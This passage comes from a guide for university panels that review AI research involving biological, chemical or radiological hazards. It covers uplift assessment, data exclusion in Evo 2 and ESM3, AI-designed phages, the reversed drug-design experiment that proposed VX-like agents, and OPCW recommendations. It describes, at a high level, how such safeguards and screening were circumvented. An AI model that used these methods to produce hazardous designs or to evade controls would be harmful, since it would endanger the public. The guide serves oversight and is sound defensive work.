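- connects the system to new design tools, ordering systems or laboratory equipment;
- gives more people access, or releases more than it originally planned.

The team should report any unexpected dangerous capability as soon as it finds one. One panel member can decide within a few days whether a change to an approved project is minor. Work on the approved version can usually continue while the new use waits. If a test has revealed a dangerous capability, the panel may need to pause the existing work too.

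Suppose a group has approval for a model that improves industrial enzymes. A year later, a student wants to spend an afternoon fine-tuning it on data about proteins from a human virus. The new data should reopen the review, even though the fine-tuning takes very little computing and the original model was harmless.

Approvals should also expire. The draft NIH policy would allow three years for laboratory work, which is probably too long for an AI project. Pannu and colleagues argue that risk assessments can no longer stay fixed for long periods, and an annual check would let the panel use new evidence. The panel could then tighten conditions or relax them, for example if tests showed that a model performed poorly on the task that had worried the reviewers.

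None of this works for an openly released model, since its developers cannot control how other people modify it. Before release, the panel has to consider how people are likely to modify the model.

### Screening questions

Lists made for biological hazards do not fit chemicals or radioactive material well, so a questionnaire for all three should ask about effects they have in common. Researchers can answer each question below with yes, no or not sure. A project should go to the expert screen if the answer to any of the first six questions is yes or not sure. The seventh helps the expert decide how urgent and thorough the review should be. A university should try the questions on past projects before relying on them, because the wording is only a starting point.

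1. Will the project collect data about harmful organisms, toxins, toxic chemicals, or radioactive or nuclear material, or use such data to train or fine-tune a model?
2. If the project succeeds, could the model, data or results help someone make such a material, obtain it or spread it?
3. Could they help someone make it more harmful, harder to detect or harder to treat?
4. Could they help someone get round a safeguard, such as a supplier's checks, an inspection or a radiation alarm?
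5. Will the project test whether an AI system can do any of these things?
6. Will an AI system choose, order or carry out work with such materials without a person approving each step?
7. Will anyone outside the team receive the model's weights, the data, the code or detailed results?

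## Assessing a project with biological hazards

A panel reviewing a biological AI project has to decide whether the project's benefits justify the harm it might make possible. The panel has no Risk Group to start from, so it needs a set order of questions. Otherwise, members can easily spend the meeting on the most frightening outcome before anyone asks how likely it is.

### Biological models and language models

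A reviewer's questions depend on the kind of model. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a congressional subcommittee that language models could increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack. Biological models are mostly research tools for expert scientists, and the worry is that they could help these scientists design something worse than anything now available. Specialists call this "raising the ceiling of harm".

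| | Biological model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may gain most | Specialists who can judge a design and have a laboratory | People with some training but little experience |
| Main question | Could an expert design something that existing tools could not produce? | Could a less skilled person complete known work that would otherwise defeat them? |
| Most useful evidence | Laboratory tests of designs, using harmless organisms | Comparisons of people working with and without the model |
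| Can the model refuse a request? | Generally no, so controls on data and access matter more | Yes, if the developer trains it to |

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a language model than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed than new abilities. Trials with novices can therefore miss part of the risk.

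Language models and biological models are also becoming harder to separate. Pannu notes that AI agents and coding tools make biological models easier for non-experts to use. If a project connects the two, the panel should ask both sets of questions.

### The assessment in order

Applicants should first state who would benefit from the project, how soon, and how much of the benefit depends on the hazardous part. For example, a team that wants to treat bacterial infections may not need data on human viruses. Panels should hold claims of benefit to the same standard as claims of risk. If they consider a model's danger theoretical until someone tests its designs in a laboratory, they should consider any cure expected from it theoretical until then too.

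The panel then asks who could misuse the result. Chan and colleagues distinguish several kinds of potential misusers. Someone acting alone mainly gains information and help with problems, but still lacks skill and equipment. An organised group can pool its skills and act on the same information. State programmes may gain relatively less because they can already do so much, although a small improvement could matter more in their hands. Insiders already have authorised access and can get past checks meant for strangers. A university panel may find insiders awkward to discuss because they are colleagues and students, but it can ask which people will have access to both the model and a suitable laboratory.

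Next, the panel estimates uplift by comparing the project with what existing tools allow. The comparison needs a specific alternative, such as a public model or a skilled scientist working without AI. Published studies do not always supply one. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, complained that an early version of a study of AI-designed viruses had no explicit baselines, which made it difficult to tell what the model had contributed.

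A panel that compares each project only with the latest public model could approve a large increase in risk through a series of small steps. If every new model is slightly more capable than the one before, each will seem to add little. The panel should also compare projects with the tools that existed on a fixed date, such as the day it was set up.

The panel must also identify the laboratory obstacles that remain. Someone still has to make the design, grow the organism and test whether it behaves as predicted. For each stage, reviewers should ask who has the skill, equipment and materials, and whether AI might weaken the obstacle. One such obstacle is suppliers' screening of DNA orders. Chan and colleagues describe work by Wittmann and colleagues (2025), who used protein-design tools to produce variants of proteins of concern that existing screening did not reliably detect. The researchers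 disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised screening methods performed substantially better. Their work shows that a safeguard can fall behind design tools, but not that anyone could turn the variants into a weapon.

The severity of a biological hazard depends heavily on whether the agent can spread. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review of AI protein design, compares a toxin that has no self-replicating means of delivery to a chemical weapon. It also reports that experts disagree about whether anyone could effectively design a pandemic pathogen.

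To assess reversibility, reviewers should ask whether vaccines, treatments or public-health measures could contain an outbreak, and what the university could undo if the panel made a mistake. The university can close access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot close access to a model it has released.

Finally, the panel records its uncertainty. Each estimate needs a low, middle and high value, a reason for the range, and a note of what evidence would narrow it. There are some questions that no university panel can answer. According to Scientific American, it is unclear whether a model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it or could extrapolate from more general viral data. It is also unclear how quickly early signs of an ability to design viruses would lead to a full ability. If the panel writes these questions down, it will know which decisions to reopen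 when someone answers them.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

The strongest evidence on what biological models can design comes from bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete phage genomes. These models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The team generated thousands of genomes, synthesised nearly 300 and obtained 16 working phages.

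The researchers used a natural phage as a template for the models' designs. It has only 11 genes, and biologists have studied it for decades. Designs were less likely to work the more they differed from natural phages. Three of the five designs with up to 25 changes to their proteins worked, compared with 11 of 42 with 25 to 50 changes and two of 14 with 50 to 75. No design with more than 75 changes worked, and most of the failed designs had far more than that.

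King and colleagues compared these results with the expected effect of random mutations. They estimated that only about 2% of genomes with fewer than 25 random changes to their proteins would survive, and almost none with more. The models had evidently learned something about which changes a phage can tolerate, although the least altered group contained only five designs. But to judge the added risk, a reviewer needs to compare the results with what skilled phage biologists could do using older methods.

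The study also gives early evidence of benefit. A mixture of the designed phages overcame two strains of bacteria that resisted the template phage, while a mixture of natural relatives did not. The tests used laboratory cultures, and nobody has yet shown that the designed phages are safe or effective in patients.

Scientists disagree about the risk from genome language models. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo argues that it is lower than with ordinary language models, because a laboratory has to test the genomes one by one and most of them fail. The microbiologist Simon Clarke warns that other scientists may be less careful. García Ojalvo's argument is convincing when applied to people without a laboratory, but less so for a well-equipped group, which could run a few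 hundred tests and might need only one success.

The study shows that a model can produce a complete viral genome that works, so a panel can no longer dismiss that step as speculation. It does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. King and colleagues chose a small, safe phage and a harmless host, and they expect larger phages to be more difficult, partly because of the cost of making and assembling the DNA.

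The study also raises a practical problem for biosafety committees. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage research group, told the Science Media Centre that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, so the organisms did not always match their designs. Pannu points out that risk assessment under the NIH Guidelines assumes a scientist deliberately chose each genetic change. A generative model may instead draw on anything in its training data. An IBC that receives such a project should decide who will examine the designs before anyone makes them and who will check the resulting organisms. King and colleagues worked at the usual biosafety level for phages with extra precautions, and they advise future groups to consult safety and security specialists throughout a project.

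### The data left out of Evo 2

Many panels will face the same decision as the developers of Evo 2. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) says the team excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms because of ethical and safety risks. The team then released the weights, code and training data openly.

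Descriptions of the exclusion vary. NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, lists the viruses of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) as excluded. But *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) mentions only viruses that can infect human cells. The difference would matter to a panel worried about crops or livestock, so applicants should list what they excluded rather than describe it in general terms.

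Trump and colleagues report that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse on human viruses, so it would be less useful to a public-health team studying a new one. Much of the model's benefit remained, however. Arc Institute says the model was over 90% accurate at predicting which changes to a breast cancer gene were harmless and which might cause disease, a task that involves human genes rather than viruses.

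There is some evidence that the exclusion worked. When people prompted Evo 2 for the missing viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological ai*. King and colleagues also say that leaving out the data prevents the model from designing viruses of eukaryotes. Their claim is about the model as its developers trained it, so it does not conflict with the later experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned the model on viral data. That experiment was also about identifying variants, which is much easier than designing a working virus.

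Chan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ESM3, a protein model. Its developers had removed sequences relevant to biosafety, but testers still recovered known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts. Leaving out data makes misuse harder and may put it out of reach for people who lack the expertise to change a model. But if the weights are public, a panel should not assume that the missing ability is permanently gone.

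### An invented case: a university genome model

All the numbers in this case are invented. A university group wants to train a genome model on DNA from bacteria and phages so that it can design treatments for resistant infections. It also wants to include viruses that infect people, because this would help doctors identify viruses in patients' samples. The group plans to release the model's weights. The panel makes three estimates for the ten years after release.

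| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability that someone uses the model to cause an outbreak | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths in such an outbreak | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Lives the model saves | 5 | 20 | 80 |

Expected deaths are the added probability multiplied by the number of deaths. The middle values give one expected death against 20 lives saved, so the panel would approve the project. The panel then changes one estimate at a time to its least favourable value.

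| Estimate changed | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | Approve |
| Benefit falls to its low value | 1 | 5 | Approve |
| Severity rises to its high value | 10 | 20 | Approve |
| Probability rises to its high value | 100 | 20 | Refuse |

The probability of misuse is the only estimate that can reverse the verdict by itself, and it is also the least certain. Its high value is 10,000 times its low value, compared with 1,000 times for severity and 16 times for benefit. The verdict changes when the probability reaches 1 in 5,000, which is well within the panel's range. High severity and low benefit together also reverse the verdict, because the project would then be expected to cause 10 deaths and save five lives.

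The panel would do better to ask why anyone believes the probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000 than to refine its estimate of benefit, which could take months and bring it no closer to a decision. If severity and benefit keep their middle values, refusal would be justified even if the panel gave the high figure only a one-in-five chance of being right and the middle figure a four-in-five chance.

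The panel should also consider a safer version of the project. Suppose leaving out the human viruses would reduce the benefit from 20 lives to 16 and make misuse a tenth as likely, while severity stays at its middle value.

| Version | Probability estimate | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With human viruses | Middle | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| With human viruses | High | 100 | 20 | −80 |
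| Without human viruses | Middle | 0.1 | 16 | about 16 |
| Without human viruses | High | 10 | 16 | 6 |

Leaving out the data leads to about three more deaths if the middle estimate is right, but 86 fewer if the high estimate is right. The panel should approve this version because it protects against the larger loss and still lets the group pursue the phage treatments. However, the tenfold reduction is itself a guess. It would be smaller if outsiders could easily put the data back, and the panel might then want to restrict access to the weights too.

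### When to use a precautionary rule

A precautionary rule lets a panel restrict a project without proof that it would cause harm. The invented case suits such a rule because the possible harm is severe, the panel cannot undo the release, and no affordable test would show in time how likely the harm is. A safer version would also keep most of the benefit. The case for precaution is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. For example, a panel has less reason to refuse in advance if it can keep a model on the university's servers for a year and watch how people use it.

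Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke propose a firmer rule in a commentary in *Science*. They argue that nobody should use AI to generate genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. Such genomes might encode new pathogens that existing countermeasures could not contain. A fixed prohibition is easy to explain to applicants, and a panel applying it does not have to rely on a probability that nobody can estimate.

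Critics can reasonably object that precaution would block valuable work. Some people who study dangerous viruses develop vaccines against them. Pannu notes that a model able to design a harmless virus for delivering gene therapy could also design a more harmful virus, so a broad ban on that ability would stop the therapy too. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done in the open* describes phages as a promising weapon against resistant bacteria. Refusing projects also harms people, although nobody can identify them. In the invented case, if the middle estimates were right, refusing the project outright would prevent one expected death but lose 20 lives.

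The objection is strongest against a rule that considers only the worst case. Even without the human viruses, the hypothetical project would fail if the panel used the high estimates for both probability and severity, with 100 expected deaths against 16 lives saved. A panel that required every project to pass this test would approve almost nothing. The panel should require anyone who proposes a high estimate to explain how the harm would happen, who would cause it and which obstacles they would overcome.

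A narrow restriction also addresses much of the objection. The panel can exclude one dataset or require managed access, and let the rest of the project continue. Trump and colleagues, writing about delayed model releases, recommend naming the function that causes concern and the evidence that would end the delay. The same practice would suit a university. A group might keep its model's weights private until independent testers had checked for a particular ability, with a date by which the panel must review the restriction.

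The timing of a review also gives some support to precaution. Reviewers know less early in a project but have more control over it, a trade-off that Trump and colleagues discuss as Collingridge's dilemma. A panel can lift a restriction if the model proves harmless, but it cannot undo a release. This favours temporary restrictions over permanent ones, and does not justify keeping a restriction after evidence has removed the reason for it.

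### Common errors

A sequence can look right to software and still do nothing in a cell, but reviewers sometimes count predictions as working organisms. *Agentic AI for trustworthy synthetic microbial genomics* warns that "plausibility is not the same as validity". Before King and colleagues turned to their template, they asked Evo 2 for phage-like sequences in general, and software classified about a third of them as viral. Reviewers should not read that figure as the share that would work, because it measures only resemblance.

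Chan and colleagues distinguish between steps that people often confuse: predicting a protein's structure, designing a protein, generating a whole genome, making a living organism from it and making a hazardous one. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. They cite reports that 97% of the antimicrobial peptides (short protein fragments that kill microbes) designed by the EDEN family of models showed activity in experiments, compared with roughly 5% of the phage genomes. If an application says that a model has produced thousands of viral genomes, the panel should ask how many of them were physically made and how many worked.

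Reviewers should also consider how people might use a model together with other tools and resources. Trump and colleagues warn that the riskiest future systems may be those that link ordinary-looking steps, such as searching, designing and troubleshooting, and they want reviewers to examine the whole chain. In a risk table that they describe as a rough guide rather than a validated score, Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one when the user is an insider, can order synthetic DNA or has a system that runs experiments autonomously.

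Researchers have started to measure such combinations. *BioTIER* (2026) mentions a benchmark called ABLE, which tests how well language models use protein-design tools, but it also describes an important gap between scores on biology tests and ability in a real laboratory. A panel can account for this by estimating the added risk twice, first assuming that people use the model by itself and then assuming that they connect it to the best publicly available tools. If the group plans to release the model, the panel should base its decision on the second estimate.

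Finally, a panel may treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. In February 2025, *Responsible AI in biotechnology* found no public report of anyone directly testing the misuse potential of biological design tools. A reviewer could not conclude from this that the tools were safe, because there were no public test results to judge them by.

A clean test result is more reassuring if the test was likely to detect the hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the developers run a test that would detect the ability 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm, and they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%. If the test would have detected the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If nobody has run a test, it is still 10%. When applicants report that they found no dangerous ability,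 the panel should ask how they looked for one and how likely they were to find it if it existed.

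## Assessing a project with toxic chemicals

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company had never considered the question. To answer it, a team there changed the company's software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

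*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described the experiment, which has become the standard example of chemical risk from AI. It is also a good test of what a review could have done, because the team meant well and broke no obvious rule.

### Who could have stopped the experiment

The request came from the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its conferences examine how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. The company did not need to ask a committee for approval. If it had, the respectable host and defensive purpose would probably have reassured most committees.

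Nobody outside the company seems to have approved the run in advance. NIH grants had helped pay for the company's software, but NIH's biosafety rules cover engineered DNA and RNA. Chemical hygiene rules protect people who handle chemicals, and the run took place on a computer. A threshold based on computing power would also have missed the project. The team used open-source data and a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

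The results made Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, uneasy. The list of molecules already existed, but they decided not to narrow it down further or test any of them. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had shown the threat.

Outsiders checked the work when the team wanted to publish. Ekins says in a later slide presentation, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the article before the team submitted it. This check was not fully independent because one of the four authors worked at the laboratory, though he contributed in a personal capacity. The authors censored the text themselves, and the journal's editor and peer reviewers then cut more details. The peer reviewers could see details of the method that the published article withholds.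 Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors.

Before the run, reviewers could have asked for a safer demonstration. The team could have used a harmless property, such as solubility, to show that anyone can reverse a model's objective. The audience might have found this less convincing, but nobody would have had to guard a file of possible poisons. If the reviewers had accepted the original plan, they could still have limited the number of molecules and decided who could open the file and when the company would destroy it.

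"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" recommended controls on access to models, a hotline for reporting people who design toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and more ethics training, particularly for computing students. Users might have to join a waiting list while the company providing a model checked their credentials. They would then send requests to the company's servers, where software could restrict what the model produced and how many molecules each user could generate. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the company that ran the paper's experiment, said it would apply such restrictions to its own models.

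In his slides, Ekins calls for oversight of in silico research that could produce dual-use models, a benefit-risk assessment before work starts, and a plan for sharing or withholding the results. He also asks whether the team should have published the article at all, and whether others might use restrictions on AI as part of a wider attack on science.

Training alone would probably not have prevented the experiment. The company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins without anyone there thinking about misuse. Evans (2022) argues in *When All Research Is Dual Use* that institutions, economics and politics help determine whether scientists ask about misuse. A compulsory form at the start of a project would prompt people to consider it when they have no reason to think of it themselves.

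### From a predicted poison to a weapon

The fullest criticism came from von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*. He accepts that anyone can reverse a drug-design model, and says people in the field already knew this. But he considers an AI-designed chemical weapon very unlikely, because no model could reliably tell whether a molecule was practical to make. Many promising drugs fail at that stage or in later trials. A weapon also needs more than toxicity, and anyone able to develop one could use a known agent, so there is little reason to invent another. He concludes that regulation would burden honest chemists without stopping a determined government.

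The security scholar Margaret Kosal says in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that making a toxic compound and handling it safely takes advanced chemistry and engineering. This is harder with a new compound, because nobody has studied how it behaves. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has often failed in practice. She thinks controls on access could be premature until someone shows that the technology would readily help.

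The usual reply is that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine, and was not evidence about those particular molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested them. The concern about misuse remains even if every molecule on the list was harmless.

The reply is correct, but a panel still has to estimate uplift, because redirecting a model is dangerous only if the results help someone. A list of 40,000 untested structures is of very little use to a person without a laboratory. A skilled team could use it to decide what to try first, although the team could also choose from known agents.

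Part of the criticism is now out of date. Von Csefalvay conceded that malicious people would want an agent they could make without controlled ingredients, but said that the models of 2022 did not help with this. *The Sarin shortcut* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) credits controls on ingredients with keeping nerve agents out of amateurs' reach and argues that AI is weakening them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, recommends that the organisation itself search for routes that rely on uncontrolled chemicals. The recommendation is a precaution and does not prove that AI has found any such route. Still, a panel should no longer assume that design software can offer only the name of a molecule.

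### Why safety models contain knowledge of harm

Toxicologists can rarely leave hazardous data out of a model's training set, because a model that warns chemists about poisonous compounds has to be trained on such compounds, and the most toxic ones are often the most informative. The developers of the genome model Evo 2, by contrast, could leave out data on human viruses and still have a useful model.

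Medicines and poisons also overlap. *Drugs as Chemical Weapons* finds that virtually every known group of chemical warfare agents has a direct or indirect link to medicine, because medicines and these agents both work by changing how the body functions. According to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, doctors found that mustard gas suppressed the white blood cells of exposed soldiers, which made it a promising starting point for cancer treatment. Before its experiment with toxic molecules, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used its software to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent VX, since such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. A panel that refused every project connected with a nerve agent's target would therefore block some dementia research.

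Removing the most dangerous examples from the training data may not work either. The company's data contained mainly pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs, and did not include the nerve agents that the software later proposed. The model had learned general relationships between structure and effect, which were enough for it to generate those agents.

It is more useful for the panel to look at what the software does. A toxicity predictor scores molecules that a user supplies, while a generator proposes new ones. A generator guided by a predictor can search for molecules with whatever properties its user chooses to reward. A predictor alone is safer but still carries some risk. The OPCW warns that someone could use a public prediction service to score large numbers of variants without doing any traceable laboratory work.

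### How accurate the predictions are

The OPCW cites models that predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test for 190,000 chemicals, with an average balanced accuracy of 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazardous chemicals that a model correctly flags and the share of harmless ones that it correctly clears. When scientists repeated the animal tests, the results agreed 81% of the time on average.

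The first figure measures how often a model matches recorded results, and the second measures how often repeated animal tests agree with each other. Comparing them therefore does not show that the models are a better guide to toxicity than the animal tests. An average can also hide poor performance on the few extremely toxic compounds that matter most to a hazard panel.

A model's predictions tend to be less accurate for molecules unlike any in its training data. In the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment, the proposed molecules were in a completely different region of chemical properties from the compounds used to train the model to predict lethal doses. Urbina and colleagues presented this as a striking result, but it is also a reason to distrust the predictions, because the model was extrapolating.

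As with the screening questionnaire, even an accurate model produces mostly false leads when extreme toxicity is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 new molecules are extremely toxic, and that a model flags 87% of those and wrongly flags 13% of the rest. It will flag 87 extremely toxic molecules and 1,287 others, so only about 6% of its warnings will be right. A company looking for safe products can drop everything flagged. Anyone looking for a poison would have to make and test about 16 flagged molecules for each extremely toxic one they found, which is a serious obstacle for an individual but a much smaller one for a government laboratory.

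More accurate models will be easier to misuse, but they will also prevent more accidents. Applicants should report accuracy separately for highly toxic compounds and for compounds unlike the training data. The panel may need to keep the detailed results confidential, because they could show where a model is reliable enough to misuse.

### Lists of chemicals and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons completely. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine much of what governments must declare and what inspectors check.

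The schedules are a poor filter for AI output, a purpose they were not written for. Some entries cover families of related compounds, but the OPCW estimates that thousands of relatives of known agents could be similarly lethal and still fall outside current controls. The lists also change slowly. Member states last added nerve agents to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list, in 2020, and little public information about those agents is available even now. Software that checks only for listed chemicals would clear a new molecule because it is not on the lists.

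The treaty avoids this problem because its ban does not depend on the schedules. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, industry, farming, research, and protection against chemical weapons. An unlisted molecule is therefore illegal if someone makes it to poison people, and a hospital may lawfully use a highly toxic drug.

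The criterion has limits for a panel that reviews AI. A file of predicted structures is not a toxic chemical. The Convention also bans the development of chemical weapons, so designing one with the intention of making it could break the law, but a researcher with a peaceful purpose would have no such intention. The panel can ask applicants about their purpose, but it cannot know the purposes of everyone who later downloads their model.

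The panel can still usefully borrow its test of type and quantity by asking whether the planned output fits the stated purpose. A team that wants to remove toxic candidates from a drug project needs a warning about each one. It has little need for a ranked list of the most lethal molecules its software can find, so a plan to produce one should prompt further questions.

### What the OPCW's working group found

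The OPCW, based in The Hague, implements the Convention. Its working group on AI had 15 members from universities, industry and the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. The group worked throughout 2025 and published its findings and 16 recommendations in March 2026.

On chemical design, the group concentrated on retrosynthesis software, which starts from a target molecule and works backwards to simpler ingredients. Experienced chemists used to do much of this planning from knowledge that is hard to write down. Software can now help them find routes and choose reaction conditions, which saves time and reduces the expertise needed. People still need to obtain the ingredients and carry out the reactions, although automated laboratories could take over some of that work.

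Some suppliers sell this software to industrial customers under contract, while others offer it online with little or no check on who uses it. Anyone can install the open-source versions on a private computer, where no supplier can see what they ask for.

The group said that toxicity prediction models could help inspectors assess poorly understood agents, choose protective equipment and prepare for new threats, but could also help someone without much chemistry training pick out harmful compounds. It also warned that someone might design a hazardous compound so that AI detection systems mistake it for a harmless one.

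Four recommendations bear most directly on this work. The OPCW's staff should:

- keep a current list of suppliers of synthesis-planning software and try to make them aware of the risks;
- build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers;
- develop a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of requests or anonymous access for sensitive ones;
- explore AI tools that map the chemicals related to known agents, including possible routes that avoid controlled ingredients.

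The last of these creates its own hazard, because a map of gaps in chemical controls would help the OPCW close them but would also help anyone who stole the map exploit them. A university that took on such work should have it reviewed as carefully as any other dual-use project, no matter who asked for it.

The signs of misuse also need careful handling. Toxicologists routinely ask about dangerous compounds, so a system that treated every such request as suspicious would raise many false alarms. The group's draft list refers to work without a "legitimate context", and someone who understands the research has to judge whether a project has one.

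None of this sets up a review of research projects. The working group advises the OPCW, which has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and no rule requires universities to follow the group's report. A panel can still use the safeguards that the group considered for suppliers: checking users' identity and purpose, blocking attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

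### Do developers test chemical risk less thoroughly?

The claim that AI developers neglect chemical risk was well founded in 2025. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it ran no internal tests specific to chemical risks because it prioritized biological ones. OpenAI said in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that it prioritized biological tests and used them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

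The companies had reason to use this order, because a disease, unlike a poison, can spread from person to person. Some skills also carry over between biology and chemistry, such as finding reliable sources and correcting a failed procedure, so a model that does poorly on hard biology questions may well do poorly on hard chemistry questions.

That inference is weakest where the two fields differ. Virology questions cannot measure how well a model plans a chemical synthesis or suggests a substitute for a controlled ingredient. A model connected to retrosynthesis software could be much more capable in chemistry than we would expect from its biology scores.

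It is harder to tell from the companies' ratings whether the gap has closed. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds each cover both chemical and biological weapons, so a single rating does not show how much of the evidence behind it came from chemistry. The claim is therefore best checked for each model. If a project relies on a commercial language model for chemistry, the panel should look in the system card for tests of chemical tasks rather than rely on the combined rating.

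Research on how to review models also focuses more on biology than on chemistry. When the OPCW's group looked for a way to test chemical models for dangerous capabilities, it turned to a proposal by Pannu and colleagues written for biology. The pre-development review proposed by Hanke and colleagues applies to models trained on substantial amounts of biological data. A model trained on chemical structures and lethal doses might not qualify, so a university that adopts their criteria should state that they also cover toxicity and synthesis-planning models.

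### Questions for the reviewer

A panel can use these questions after the general ones about benefit, likely misusers, uplift, remaining laboratory obstacles and reversibility. At least one person in the discussion should have made compounds in a laboratory, since software specialists may overestimate how useful a predicted structure is.

1. How much detail does the model give about harm? A broad hazard class is enough for many safety decisions, while a predicted lethal dose lets a user rank poisons.
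2. Does the software only score molecules that users supply, or does it also propose new ones?
3. Who could reverse the software's aim, and how much work would it take?
4. How accurate is the model for extremely toxic compounds and for compounds unlike its training data?
5. Will a synthesis planner suggest a route to any molecule, or does it check the target and the ingredients first? Does the check cover relatives of listed chemicals?
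6. Could the project help someone avoid controlled ingredients, detection or medical treatment?
7. What will the team do with a hazardous result that it did not expect?

The third question deserves the most time when the team plans to release its code or weights, because people with their own copy can change what the software looks for.

### An invented case: safer flame retardants

The details of this case are invented. A university group wants to help manufacturers replace hazardous flame retardants. It plans to train a toxicity predictor on 12,000 compounds, 300 of them extremely toxic, and connect it to a generator that proposes safer alternatives. The group wants to publish the weights of both models.

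The panel first considers removing the 300 compounds from the data. In a pilot study, the predictor caught 88% of severely toxic candidates with the full data and 70% without those compounds. If manufacturers screened 1,000 candidates, 50 of them severely toxic, the full model would miss six and the reduced model would miss 15. Laboratory staff might then handle the nine additional toxic candidates that got through the first check. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment also suggests that a generator might find extremely toxic molecules even without the 300 compounds. The panel therefore lets the group keep the data and restricts access to the software.

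It approves the project for one year on these conditions:

- The predictor runs as an online service for registered users. It returns a broad hazard class, without a lethal dose, and accepts no more than 200 molecules per user each day.
- The generator stays on the university's server, and only named collaborators may use it.
- Nobody may set the generator to seek higher toxicity, even as a test, without a new approval.
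- If the generator proposes a molecule that the team believes is extremely toxic, the team keeps it out of papers and shared files and tells the panel's chair within one working day.
- Before anyone makes a proposed compound, the department's chemical hygiene officer must approve the work.

A patient user could still score 40,000 molecules under the daily limit, but it would take 200 days, which gives staff time to notice. However, the conditions also prevent other scientists from inspecting the weights or retraining the predictor for their own products. To let them check the accuracy claims, the group agrees to run test sets that outside laboratories send in.

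One panel member objects that similar predictors are already public, so withholding this one protects nobody. The panel cannot tell whether she is right, because the group has not compared its predictor with the public ones. The panel gives the group six months to make the comparison. If the new predictor is no better than the best public one at identifying extremely toxic compounds, the panel will allow the group to release the predictor's weights, but the generator will stay on the server.

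## Assessing a project with radiological or nuclear hazards

In a project that involves radiation, the AI model might help someone spread radioactive material, help someone build a nuclear bomb, or make mistakes that injure patients. The panel should first determine which of these dangers the project poses, because the obstacles to harm, the relevant experts and the law differ for each.

### Dispersal, explosives and dangerous mistakes

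A radiological weapon exposes people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals, factories and laboratories all use such material. As with a poison, the amount of material limits the harm.

A nuclear explosive releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms. It needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a few countries produce.

Safety-critical software is a different problem because the danger is that someone with good intentions acts on a wrong answer. A model might plan a patient's radiotherapy, advise reactor operators or estimate a worker's radiation dose. Reviewers should ask how the software fails, who would notice, and whether staff could still do the job without it. Questions about likely misusers and uplift are mostly irrelevant. Other bodies may already have authority over such a project, including an IRB if patients take part, so the panel should find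 out what they will check.

### Control of material

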